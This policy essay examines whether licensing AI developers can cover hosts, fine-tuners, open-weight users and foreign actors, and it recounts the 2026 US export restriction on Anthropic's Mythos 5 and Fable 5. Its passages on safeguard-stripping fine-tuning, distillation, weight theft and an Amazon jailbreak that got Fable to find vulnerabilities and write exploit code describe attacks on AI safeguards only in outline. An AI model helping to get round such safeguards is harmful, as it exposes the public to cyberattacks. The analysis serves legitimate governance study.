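# Why licensing AI developers leaves parts of the AI ecosystem uncovered

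## What an AI development license is, and who makes and uses AI models

An AI development license is a government permission that a company must obtain before it trains, releases or exports an AI model. The government can refuse or withdraw it. Politicians, researchers and some AI companies began publicly proposing such licenses in 2023, and bills before the US Congress in late 2026 revive the idea. The proposals target frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available at the time, because supporters fear that these models could help people build biological weapons or attack computer networks. The main practical objection is that a license binds a few large developers, while other people adapt those developers' models, download free ones, work abroad or ignore the law. The strength of this objection depends on who is involved in making and using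 a model, from chip manufacturers to users, and on what a government can make each of them do.

### Permission, registration, disclosure and liability

*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) describes licensing as the authorization of an activity that the law otherwise prohibits. For example, a company that wants to sell a vaccine in the United States must first send the Food and Drug Administration data on the product, the manufacturer and the clinical studies, and wait while officials review it and sometimes inspect the plant.

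Registration, unlike licensing, allows an activity by default and requires only that people file information with an authority. For instance, anyone who agrees to act in the United States as the agent of a foreign principal must register with the Department of Justice within ten days. Willful failure to register is a crime, but no official first decides whether the person is fit for the work. If the authority can refuse the filing, the procedure is a license, whatever it is called. American pesticide makers "register" their products, but the Environmental Protection Agency weighs costs and benefits before it approves one, so this registration is effectively a license.

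Disclosure duties require a company to publish information, such as how it tested a model, and leave customers, researchers and journalists to act on it. Liability allows people who have been harmed to sue for damages. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, traces support for licensing to a worry that the harms from some advanced systems could be too severe for a regime that applies only after they occur. Liability would not solve the coverage problem either, because a court also needs a defendant it can find.

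A license can apply at several stages of a model's life. Smith distinguishes assembling the hardware, training the model and deploying it to users. In his example, Microsoft would need a license for the data center, and OpenAI would need one license to train a model there and another to offer it to customers. He argues that regulating only deployment would fail to address the theft of a model during training. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) uses aviation, drug and nuclear licensing as templates for this kind of approval.

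Software developers use the word "license" differently, to mean the copyright terms under which they share their work. "Terms of use" is a clearer name for these. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found permissive open-source terms on 61.4% of the 500 top models it examined, 223 of them under a standard text called Apache 2.0. Some developers set stricter conditions. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) cites BLOOM, a language model from the BigScience research project, whose terms prohibit uses such as surveillance and disinformation. These are private conditions that a developer offers to everyone. No official vets the people who download the model, and a user who breaks the terms wrongs the developer, though other laws may also apply.

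### Chips, cloud servers and the developer

Developers train frontier models on specialized chips, which they own or rent from cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, the first and largest stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

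States can govern chips more directly than any other part of the chain. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons: large clusters draw so much power that outsiders can detect them, governments can physically keep chips from a buyer, officials can count computing power, and a handful of companies dominate key steps of chip production. Data, algorithms and finished models are easy to copy and hard to withhold. An authority could therefore require permission to export chips, keep a registry of them, or make cloud companies report customers who run very large training jobs. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes, as an incentive, that developers get the newest chips only if they join the oversight scheme.

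The developer is the company that designs and trains the model. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio and colleagues, so there are few such companies, and they have offices, bank accounts and investors. An authority can order them to test a model for dangerous abilities, secure their servers or halt a training run, and can fine them if they refuse.

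To decide which developers need a license, lawmakers often use a compute threshold, a legal line based on the number of calculations (counted as floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train a model. The threshold is convenient because developers can estimate that number before training starts, but it is a rough measure of danger. Guha and colleagues point out that better algorithms let smaller models match abilities that once needed far more computation, so a regulator might have to keep lowering the line. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that none of the threshold regimes it compares attaches a duty to inference, the computation a model performs each time someone uses it. This gap matters more than it did a few years ago because recent gains in capability have come increasingly from letting models compute longer before they answer. *Beyond Training* still regards thresholds as a useful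 first screen, which seems right because they identify the companies worth examining, although they provide little information about what happens to a model afterwards.

### Weights, open and closed

Training produces the model's weights, the numbers that encode what the model has learned. Anyone who has the weights and suitable hardware can run the model.

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and sells access through its own or a partner's servers. Because every request runs on these servers, the developer can add safeguards, which either make the model refuse harmful requests or detect and block them from outside the model. It can also suspend a customer, fix a fault for all users at once, or withdraw the model. A government with authority over the developer can order it to do any of these things.

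Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, run them and alter them. Bengio and colleagues stress that no one can recall the copies. An authority therefore has almost all of its power over the developer before publication, when it can still forbid the release, delay it or attach conditions. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Chinese company Z.AI, which co-wrote the framework, voluntarily staged the release of its GLM-5.3 model. Z.AI first gave the model to vetted security partners, then opened wider access through its servers, and published the weights only after safety evaluations. A licensing authority could require the same steps in the same order.

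Some license conditions would still have an effect after the model is published. Bengio and colleagues report that removing harmful material from the training data can prevent malicious retraining ten times more effectively than defenses added later, since a user cannot recover knowledge that the model never acquired. The protection is partial because, as Tse and colleagues note, a user can supply the missing information when using the model.

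Closed weights can also be stolen. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented case as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centers may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers. A thief would have roughly what anyone who downloads an open model has.

### Hosts, modifiers and users

Most people get open weights from a host, a company that offers models for download or runs them for others. GitHub and Hugging Face are the best-known download sites. An authority can order a host within its jurisdiction to take a model down. Bengio and colleagues judge that removal significantly hinders casual wrongdoers but is only a weak barrier to determined people, who can find a copy elsewhere. The number of models is also a difficulty, since Hugging Face already held more than 120,000 when Guha and colleagues wrote.

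A downstream modifier changes a model that someone else developed, most often by fine-tuning, which is further training on a small amount of data. A hospital supplier might fine-tune a model to write medical notes. Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards. Tse and colleagues report that a small number of harmful examples can undo safety training, and that fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has broken advanced methods for making a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge. Ordinary fine-tuning with harmless data can weaken safeguards too, so the hospital supplier may weaken them without noticing.

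The number of people with the skill to retrain a large model is a poor measure of this risk. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced actors, and their main point is how these groups interact. One capable team can strip a model's safeguards and republish it, and ordinary users can then download the altered version. An authority could require a modifier with a registered office to test its model and report the results, but it can require very little of someone who publishes from an anonymous account.

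Closed models can also be imitated. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another to give it some of the other's abilities. Bengio and colleagues cite researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples from leading systems. Distillation needs a stronger model to copy, so it cannot by itself advance the frontier, but it can spread abilities beyond the company that first built them.

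Users are the last group in the AI supply chain. A corporate user, which EU law calls a deployer, uses a model in its products or operations without having developed it. Regulators can inspect such a company, require records and human oversight, or forbid a particular use. The developer of a closed model can also cut off a company that rents it, but no supplier can do this when a company runs open weights on its own machines.

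Whether a model is closed or open also affects how an individual end user who misuses it can be stopped. The provider of a closed model can close the user's account within minutes. To act against someone running an open model at home, the state must first identify the person and then rely on criminal law and a search warrant. This is a good reason to follow the advice of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, that policymakers consider how developers release a system when allocating responsibility for harm.

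### The coverage argument and the reply to it

The objection to licensing can now take a more exact form:

1. A license changes behavior through the threat of refusal, withdrawal or punishment.
2. That threat works only on people whom the authority can identify, who are within its jurisdiction, and who have something to lose.
3. Dangerous capability also reaches people who fail at least one of these conditions.
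4. Some of the risk therefore stays outside the license, however well the authority supervises the companies inside it.

The third step has solid support. Guha and colleagues think AI licensing is particularly easy to evade, and they expect developers outside the United States to be hard to stop even if allied governments adopt similar rules. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* defines the domestic task as securing systems trained on a state's territory or by companies headquartered there, and leaves the rest to international institutions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that prevention alone is not enough once a model's weights are public.

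*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) goes further and argues that closing access to open models, on its own, moves the security problem to places that are harder to see and govern. The coverage argument does not depend on this claim, because risk can remain outside a license without growing there. Whether it grows depends on how many users a restriction drives away.

The argument is sound, but incomplete licensing can still reduce harm. Guha and colleagues observe that people fly aircraft and apply pesticides without the required licenses. Few would abolish those licenses for that reason. The value of licensing AI developers depends on how much AI capability comes from licensed developers, and for how long.

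The comparison with aviation is imperfect, however, because a single unlicensed copy of a model can supply everyone who wants it, while an unlicensed pilot flies only one aircraft. A small gap in licensing coverage may therefore allow a large share of the harm, and counting licensed companies would not reveal it.

The better defense of an incomplete licensing regime is that new capabilities take time to spread beyond the leading developers. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) models how capabilities spread as training becomes cheaper. In its model, the largest investor reaches a given capability first. Developers with moderate budgets reach it later and at a lower cost, when the largest investor is already well ahead. Licensing the leaders therefore covers a capability when it first appears, and governments and companies can prepare before it spreads,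 for instance by repairing vulnerable software or screening orders for synthetic DNA.

Open models may catch up with the best closed models quickly. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by less than a year on prominent benchmarks. Tse and colleagues note that running and fine-tuning the largest open models still takes substantial hardware and expertise, which delays access for some people.

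How useful a delay is also depends on the kind of danger. If a model becomes dangerous at a fixed level of knowledge, such as enough to guide a novice through making a pathogen, licensing the leading developers delays when outsiders reach that level but does little once they have. In a contest between attackers and defenders, such as computer security, a lasting lead can remain useful if the defenders, rather than the attackers, have the stronger model.

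### Three questions for any licensing scheme

Whether a particular scheme withstands the coverage argument is a matter of detail, and three questions bring the details out.

Who a licensing scheme covers depends on its threshold, its territorial reach, its exemptions and the activity it regulates. For example, a rule on exports may not cover domestic training, and a rule on training may not cover a company that only fine-tunes existing models.

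Legal coverage has little effect without an enforcement point, which is a person, company or object that an authority can identify and compel, inspect or seize. Customer accounts, data centers and shipments of chips are enforcement points, but a file on an unknown number of private computers is not.

Licensing AI developers will always leave some part of the AI ecosystem uncovered. It is therefore useful to estimate how large that part is and how long it is likely to stay uncovered. That means finding out which models people can still obtain without permission, how far those models trail the licensed ones, and how many people have the means to run them.

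## The 2023 proposals to license large AI developers

On May 16, 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a US Senate subcommittee how he would regulate AI. According to Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence*, his first step would be to create a new agency that licensed "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the license away.

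Senator Lindsey Graham liked the idea of licensing. In Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing, he compares AI with nuclear power, where nobody can simply decide to build a plant. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, asked for a safety review like the Food and Drug Administration's before a company offers a model to a hundred million people, and for a monitoring agency that could recall products afterwards. Christina Montgomery of IBM accepted that some tools might need a license, but she opposed a new agency and preferred rules for particular uses of AI. Graham also raised the coverage problem, telling Altman that no scheme would work without doing something about China. Altman replied that some controls had to have global effect.

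### Whom the proposals would have covered

Altman did not specify a threshold, so it is unclear which developers his proposed agency would have covered. "Any effort" could include a company that fine-tunes someone else's model to a high level of capability, but his emphasis on scale suggests OpenAI and a few competitors. People who built or adapted less capable models would not have needed a license.

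Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who led the subcommittee, proposed licensing a wider range of companies later that year. Their framework, which Senator Blumenthal's office published, covers companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, and companies that develop models for high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. A small company with no frontier model could therefore need a license. These companies would have had to "register" with an independent oversight body, which could audit applicants, and their licenses would have depended on risk management, testing before release, data governance and incident reporting. Corporate users would not have needed a license, but they would have had to tell people when AI was making decisions about them and offer a human review. The senators relied on export controls and sanctions for foreign rivals. They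 did not say what should happen to a model whose weights are already public.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) made a more detailed case. Its 24 authors came from universities, research institutes and companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and not all of them endorsed every claim. The paper proposed safety standards, a way to enforce them, and registration and reporting duties that would show authorities what developers were doing. Licensing was one option for enforcement, and another was a supervisory authority that could identify and punish violations without approving each model first.

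Their proposal covers general-purpose models that *could* have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety, because many of the duties must apply before anyone knows what a model can do. It includes general models that someone could fine-tune into a severe danger. It excludes narrow models, such as one that only designs toxic molecules, which they think more targeted laws would handle better. Anderljung and colleagues suggest using a very large amount of training computation as a first filter, and they mention 10²⁶ FLOP, perhaps more than any model had used by then. That threshold would have covered the next generation of models and few or none of those already on the market. They concede that their definition is too imprecise to serve as law.

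Guha and colleagues summarize the two licenses that the paper considers. A license to deploy a model widely would require proof that the model met the safety standards. A license to develop one could require protection against theft and a risk assessment before training. The case for the development license is that a model might be stolen, or that its developer might use it internally and never offer it to the public.

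Also in 2023, Microsoft proposed licensing both large models and the data centers that host them, which would have given an authority a building to inspect. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham proposed licenses for dominant platforms, defined by their number of users and their sales. Guha and colleagues object that OpenAI was relatively obscure before it released ChatGPT, so a company can introduce an important model before it has many customers.

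### Enforcement and the falling cost of training

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, argued against licensing altogether in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, published in AI as Normal Technology. They point out that a malicious developer can train a model without applying for a license. To catch such developers, a government must watch data centers for large training jobs. But as hardware and algorithms improve, training a model of a given capability becomes cheaper and requires less computation, so the government must watch more and more computers and persuade more and more countries to do the same.

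Narayanan and Kapoor note that the cost of training an image classifier to the same performance fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019. In 2023, training Falcon, then one of the most capable open models, took 384 chips and 60 days, which they estimate cost less than $1 million. That estimate depends on the rental price. The run's roughly 553,000 chip-hours would cost $0.8 million at the lowest hourly rate they cite and $2.3 million at the highest, although bulk buyers usually pay less. Many organizations could afford either amount.

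Falcon is weaker evidence about frontier models. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves call models like GPT-4 expensive to train, and the leading systems have since become more expensive. Jeremy Howard, whose objections appear below, thought in 2023 that about $100 million would be enough to join the leading developers, while Bengio and colleagues wrote of hundreds of millions in 2026. Fewer organizations can now afford to develop the newest capabilities, so a license on the largest training runs would still cover the companies it is meant to cover. But each capability those companies develop later becomes affordable to more outsiders.

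Narayanan and Kapoor write that licensing would at most "buy a few years of time". They mean this as a criticism, but a supporter who values licensing for the delay could accept the same estimate.

### How a fixed compute threshold loses its hold

Unlicensed developers could catch up as training becomes more efficient. Suppose a model with some dangerous ability takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today, and lawmakers set the licensing threshold at that number. If developers become *r* times more efficient each year, training a model with the same ability will take 10²⁶ / *r*ᵗ FLOP after *t* years.

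| Yearly gain in efficiency | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.72x | 5.8 × 10²⁵ | 3.4 × 10²⁵ | 2.0 × 10²⁵ |
| 3x | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 6x | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²³ |

The slowest rate is the yearly equivalent of the 44-fold fall in cost that AI as Normal Technology reports for image classifiers over seven years. That fall partly reflects cheaper hardware, and it applies to an older kind of model. The 3x and 6x rates are assumptions, chosen to show how much the answer depends on a rate nobody knows precisely. After two years, an unlicensed developer could reproduce the dangerous ability with about a ninth of the threshold at 3x, or a thirty-sixth at 6x.

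A developer who stays just below the threshold is more worrying. If training efficiency triples each year, a run slightly under 10²⁶ FLOP would after two years produce a model that originally required about 9 × 10²⁶. The developer would need no license for a model well beyond the one that had alarmed lawmakers. A fixed threshold can still cover the leading companies as long as they keep using more computation than everyone else, but it no longer marks a fixed level of danger.

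Supporters of licensing can reply that the threshold could be adjusted over time. The Center for AI Policy's *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* recommends that the oversight body adjust its thresholds as it learns more about the risks and designs of AI systems. Anderljung and colleagues likewise wanted the scope to take account of better data and algorithms. But with efficiency improving 3x a year, the authority would have to cut the threshold by almost 90 percent in two years to keep covering the same ability, and each cut would bring in smaller companies, universities and ordinary commercial projects. The authority would then have the problem Guha and colleagues describe, because it would have to handle more applications and renewals with the same shortage of technical staff.

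The licensing threshold could instead depend on what a model can do. Pillsbury, a law firm that summarized the Senate hearing, mentions a test of whether a program could be used to create novel biological agents. Such a test would cover a small model with a dangerous ability and exempt a large harmless one, but an authority can't test a model until it exists. The two measures work best in sequence. A compute threshold would determine who must report a training run, and a capability test would then determine whether the developer may release the model, though a developer who reports nothing would escape both.

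Legislators have been slow to adopt a compute threshold that falls over time. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) describes a later bill by Hawley and Blumenthal that applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, the same number that Anderljung and colleagues had mentioned two years earlier. If the compute needed for the same abilities fell threefold each year, the threshold would have had to drop to about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP by then to cover them.

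### Free models and stolen ones

Training costs do not matter to someone who can download a finished model. Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) from 2013 to 2017, makes this point in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024). The FCC oversees more than three million licenses to use the airwaves, but some people broadcast without one. Wheeler recalls a pirate station in a Brooklyn attic that consisted of a laptop and an ordinary transmitter. He expects "pirate AI" to be just as easy, since open models are free and anyone can change them.

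The comparison between pirate stations and open models makes enforcement look easier than it would be. A pirate station has to send out a signal, which the FCC traces using vans with direction-finding equipment, while a model on a private computer sends out no signal that a van could trace. The comparison also favors licensing because Wheeler describes both pirate stations and open models as weaker than their licensed rivals. Open models still trail the best closed ones, but both have improved since early 2024, so the models that a license on closed models would miss are now more capable.

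Wheeler would replace licenses with standards for the effects of AI, which a new agency would enforce against everyone. He cites the FCC's technical standards for devices that emit radio signals, which applied even to a talking Elmo toy. Such standards would cover companies below any compute threshold, an improvement on Altman's proposal. But they would do little about the pirate, whom the police would still have to find. Marcus's recall power would not affect copies that people had already downloaded.

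In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), machine-learning researcher Jeremy Howard argues that if only a few companies hold the full version of a very powerful technology, everyone who wants power or money will try to get it. Some would steal the model weights through bribery, blackmail or hacking. Richer organizations could train their own models for internal use, and the public would be left with restricted services.

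Part of Howard's argument supports the proposal he criticizes. If theft is likely, a government has a reason to require strong security for a license to develop a model, as Anderljung and colleagues suggested. Howard's point about unequal access is harder to answer, because people inside a licensed company would still have access to the unrestricted model.

Howard also thought that limits on computation were impossible to enforce, because people around the world could connect their gaming computers and train a model together. He cited Folding@home and SETI@home, in which volunteers lent their computers to scientific research, but admitted that such an effort would be hard to organize. These are imperfect precedents because they divided their work into pieces that each computer could finish alone, while the chips in a large training run must exchange results constantly. Shared training is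 a plausible way to build a useful model without a license, but in 2023 it was speculative as a way to build a frontier model.

His alternative is to regulate the use of AI in sensitive settings such as medicine, because, he argues, a model does no harm until someone uses it. But a developer can use a model internally before any outsider sees it, which is one reason to license development. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) also argues that rules on use are often much more burdensome than rules on models, because the cost of compliance falls on users and discourages them from adopting AI at all.

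### Whether a license can be both unenforceable and stifling

Many critics say that a license would fail to stop unlicensed developers and would crush competition. AI as Normal Technology makes both claims. Narayanan and Kapoor fear that a few licensed companies would supply everyone, so that one security flaw would affect thousands of applications and one hiring tool could reject the same applicant everywhere. They also expect those companies to gain influence over public opinion and AI policy. Wheeler saw something similar at the FCC, where licenses intended to protect the public came to protect the businesses that held them.

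Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, replied that the two claims can hardly both be true, because a rule either stifles the competition or does not. He made one exception, for a rule that harms other developers without stopping them.

He gave that exception too little attention, because a licensing requirement affects some developers more than others. A startup with investors, an office and customers who ask about legal compliance cannot train a model above the threshold without permission, and it may run out of money if the application takes a year. An anonymous programmer who modifies an open model faces no such pressure, and neither does a developer in a country without the rule. The requirement could therefore stop the startup without affecting the other two. There would be fewer unlicensed developers overall, but a larger share of them would be willing to break the law or beyond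 its reach.

Fines can also affect companies unequally. Nextgov reports that under the 2025 bill, a developer that deployed a model without clearance would pay $1 million a day, or $365 million a year. That would destroy most startups, but a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a single model might treat the fine as a business expense, unless the authority could also shut the model down.

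Mowshowitz is right, though, that the objections about competition and evasion limit each other. If unlicensed models are good and easy to get, licensed companies have competitors and cannot charge what they like. If lawful businesses won't use unlicensed models, licensed companies gain market power, but licensing is then effective across much of the market. A high threshold, such as 10²⁶ FLOP in 2023, exempts nearly every startup. Lowering it covers more of the risk but also burdens more people who pose little of it. Critics are inconsistent if they assume a low threshold when they discuss competition and a high one when they discuss evasion.

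Adam Thierer, whose views appear in the R Street Institute's *The Debate Is Heating Up Over Who Controls Access to AI*, makes a more careful version of the double objection. He thinks that licensing could stifle innovation and that preventing unlicensed training would take "Orwellian" surveillance. He also doubts that China would follow the same rules. These objections are consistent, because a government could enforce the rule more widely, but only by restricting liberty more than he thinks acceptable. His argument is persuasive against a plan to watch every computer. It is weaker against requiring a few cloud companies to report very large training jobs, since that would intrude on few people, although it would also leave many uncovered.

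### The comparison with drug approval

Marcus wanted a review like the FDA's, which would make a company prove its model safe before offering it widely. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, call this approval regulation, in which a government requires a minimum of experiments and bases its licensing decision at least partly on the results. They do not rule it out for AI, but they think a simple copy of it would fit frontier models poorly.

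Regulators would have difficulty defining the product to be licensed. A drug is a particular substance in a particular dose, but an AI product, as the Carnegie Endowment points out, may combine several models with other software and hardware, so regulators learn little about the whole product by approving one model. The product also changes after approval. Guha and colleagues ask when an update is large enough to need a new license, and note that the FDA has begun to approve some future changes to medical software in advance, though not its use on a different group of patients. Fine-tuning is the hard case for coverage. Requiring approval for every fine-tuned version would give the authority more applications than it could handle, but exempting them all would let a modifier remove the safeguards on which the original approval depended.

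Carpenter and Ezell also point out that the harms are deeply uncertain, and that nobody can reliably estimate their probability. A drug trial, by contrast, can count side effects among patients with a known disease. Guha and colleagues make the same contrast with crash tests, which imitate common accidents, while a general-purpose model has no fixed task for a test to imitate. They add that the danger may not come from the model, and show that Wikipedia gave much the same information about finding a pandemic pathogen as ChatGPT did. That comparison used a chatbot of the time and is poor evidence about later models, but an authority would still have to assess how much a model adds to what people can already find.

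The other two problems involve people whom the license holder does not control. Carpenter and Ezell note that the risks of AI may be transmissible. A bad drug mostly harms the patients who take it, while a model that helped someone spread a disease would harm people who had never used it. They also note that many actors share the work of building and operating an AI system, so there may be no one who answers for it as a manufacturer answers for a drug.

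Licensing could also be slow. Guha and colleagues report that the FDA's median review time for drugs was 2.8 years between 1986 and 1992, and that for standard applications it had fallen to 10.1 months by 2018. Researchers found that this was partly because the agency accepted less evidence. A ten-month review could use up most of the lead that the best closed models hold over open ones, so an unlicensed model of similar ability might be available by the time the licensed one reached the market.

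More encouragingly, the FDA had approved 950 medical devices that use AI by August 2024, which suggests that officials can judge such software when its purpose is narrow and they know the field. Carpenter and Ezell expect experience with other AI rules and better testing methods to ease some of the difficulties. *Certified Safe* (2024) supports serious consideration of approval regulation for frontier AI, but it lists three urgent priorities for the next few years and four further measures that governments should seriously pursue before they adopt such a regime.

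## The June 2026 export license requirement for Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5

Congress had not enacted any of these proposals by June 2026, when the US government used export law to require a license for two frontier models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The requirement applied only to their developer, Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI that makes the Claude models, and it lasted 18 days.

### From the executive order to the shutdown

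On June 2, President Donald Trump signed an executive order, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). He told agencies to design a voluntary framework through which developers could show the government their most capable models up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models qualified, using classified tests of their hacking ability. The order contains a disclaimer that nothing "in this section" authorizes a mandatory license or permit for developing or releasing AI models.

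The disclaimer applied only to the section on frontier models. A later section preserved any authority that agencies already had by law, which included the Commerce Department's authority to require licenses for exports.

On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small group of partners who use it to find and fix software vulnerabilities. Fable 5 had much stronger safeguards and went on general sale. 9to5Mac, citing Axios, reported that the administration had tried and failed to stop the release. Meanwhile, researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable that got around its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one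 case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Its main demand was that Anthropic "must submit an application for an individually-validated license" before exporting or transferring Mythos 5 or Fable 5, according to a Bloomberg report reprinted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered access by foreign nationals anywhere, including Anthropic employees living in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

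Anthropic could not reliably verify its users' nationality in real time. It disabled both models for every customer within hours, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

### How access returned

Mythos returned first, while Fable remained unavailable. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes a second letter, dated June 26, in which Lutnick dropped the license requirement for a list of approved organizations, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the list at any time. About 100 organizations regained access, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026).

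On June 30, Lutnick lifted the requirement for both models, and Anthropic restored Fable on its own services the next day. Customers who used it through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud had to wait longer. Reuters saw Lutnick's letter, and DW lists the three commitments Anthropic made in return: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick added that his department could reimpose the restrictions.

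Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and says it blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. When it blocks a request, an older model answers instead.

Lutnick's two letters removed the license requirement, first for some users and then for all, rather than formally granting a license. The practical effect was much the same. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, quotes Lutnick's statement that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable. A government that can set conditions for a product's return, and can withdraw the product again, is exercising the main powers of a licensing authority.

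### Whether using a hosted model counts as an export

American export rules cover technical information as well as goods. Under the deemed-export rule, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States has exported it to that person's home country. For example, an engineer in California who gives controlled chip designs to a colleague from India on a work visa has exported them to India. U.S. citizens and permanent residents do not count as foreign persons.

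Commerce can also impose a license requirement on a single company by sending it an "is informed" letter, without first publishing a rule for comment. Just Security notes that the department has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Lutnick's letter extended their use beyond hardware to cover the use of a model.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, separates three things the government might claim to control, including the model's weights and its answers. The weights are the easiest to fit into export law because they are the technology itself. But users of a hosted model never receive the weights, so a rule about weights would affect only Anthropic's foreign employees. The model's answers might also qualify as technology, which the rules define to include information necessary for developing or using a controlled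 item, if they contain instructions for a cyberattack. But that theory does not match the letter, which named the two models and no particular kind of answer.

The remaining possibility is that access to the model is itself an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this is a considerable stretch. A customer who types a question into Fable receives an answer but never sees the weights, architecture or source code. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers the export rules for the Commerce Department, explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology alone is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology.

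Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that the bureau issued three advisory opinions, in 2009, 2011 and 2014, that treated remote use of software as outside export law. Companies have relied on them since. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give the bureau power over remote access. The House would have had little reason to pass it if the bureau already had that power.

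The government's best argument is that rivals can use distillation to copy part of the technology, which would make access closer to a release than ordinary use of software is. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese developers such as DeepSeek copy abilities from its models this way. Harvard Law Review replies that the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though an expert can laboriously reconstruct source code from it. The comparison with object code is less persuasive if distillation takes as few examples as Bengio and colleagues report. But officials said they were concerned that Fable would help hackers, which has little to do with distillation.

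The letter had other legal weaknesses. One of the rules Lutnick cited concerns military-intelligence users in particular countries, including China and Russia, yet he restricted access for foreigners from every country. Mayer Brown accepts that a model with strong hacking abilities could plausibly interest foreign military intelligence, but it knows of no precedent for a worldwide requirement on those grounds. Lutnick also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies. Members of Congress asked in a *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) whether the department had followed that law's process for consulting other agencies and notifying the public. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and none was required (S&P Global, 2026).

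Dilyn Loveless, an export attorney, writes in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* that if officials think a jailbreak could give foreigners dangerous abilities, the cautious course is to stop the export first and argue about the technical merits afterwards. This is reasonable in an emergency, but it means the company and its customers bear the whole burden before anyone outside the government has checked the evidence.

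On June 23, Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority. If access to a hosted model is not an export, export law covers only transfers of the model itself, and a company can serve foreign customers from American data centers without a license. The government would then lack export authority over access to hosted models, which are the easiest to switch off.

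### Why the order took effect at once

The license requirement was easy to enforce against Anthropic. The company had an American address and executives whom prosecutors could charge. It also had a great deal to lose, since Fortune (2026) reports that it had recently filed for a stock market listing, with a valuation of more than $900 billion. Every request to Fable ran on servers belonging to Anthropic or its cloud partners, so the company could stop all use of the model at once, without Lutnick having to send an inspector or seize a computer.

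Doubts about his authority did not change what happened that evening. Anthropic disputed the reason for the order in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) but still complied. A company in that position can challenge the government in court later, but it risks prosecution if it keeps the model running in the meantime.

The same letter could not have switched off an open-weight model. Developers lose control of these models when they publish them, as Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. The order was narrow even among closed models. Anthropic says that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities that Fable had found for Amazon. It also says that every model it tested, including the small, cheap Claude Haiku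 4.5, could reproduce the demonstration of how to exploit one of those vulnerabilities. Commerce restricted none of these other models, and Rozenshtein noted reports that it had no plans to.

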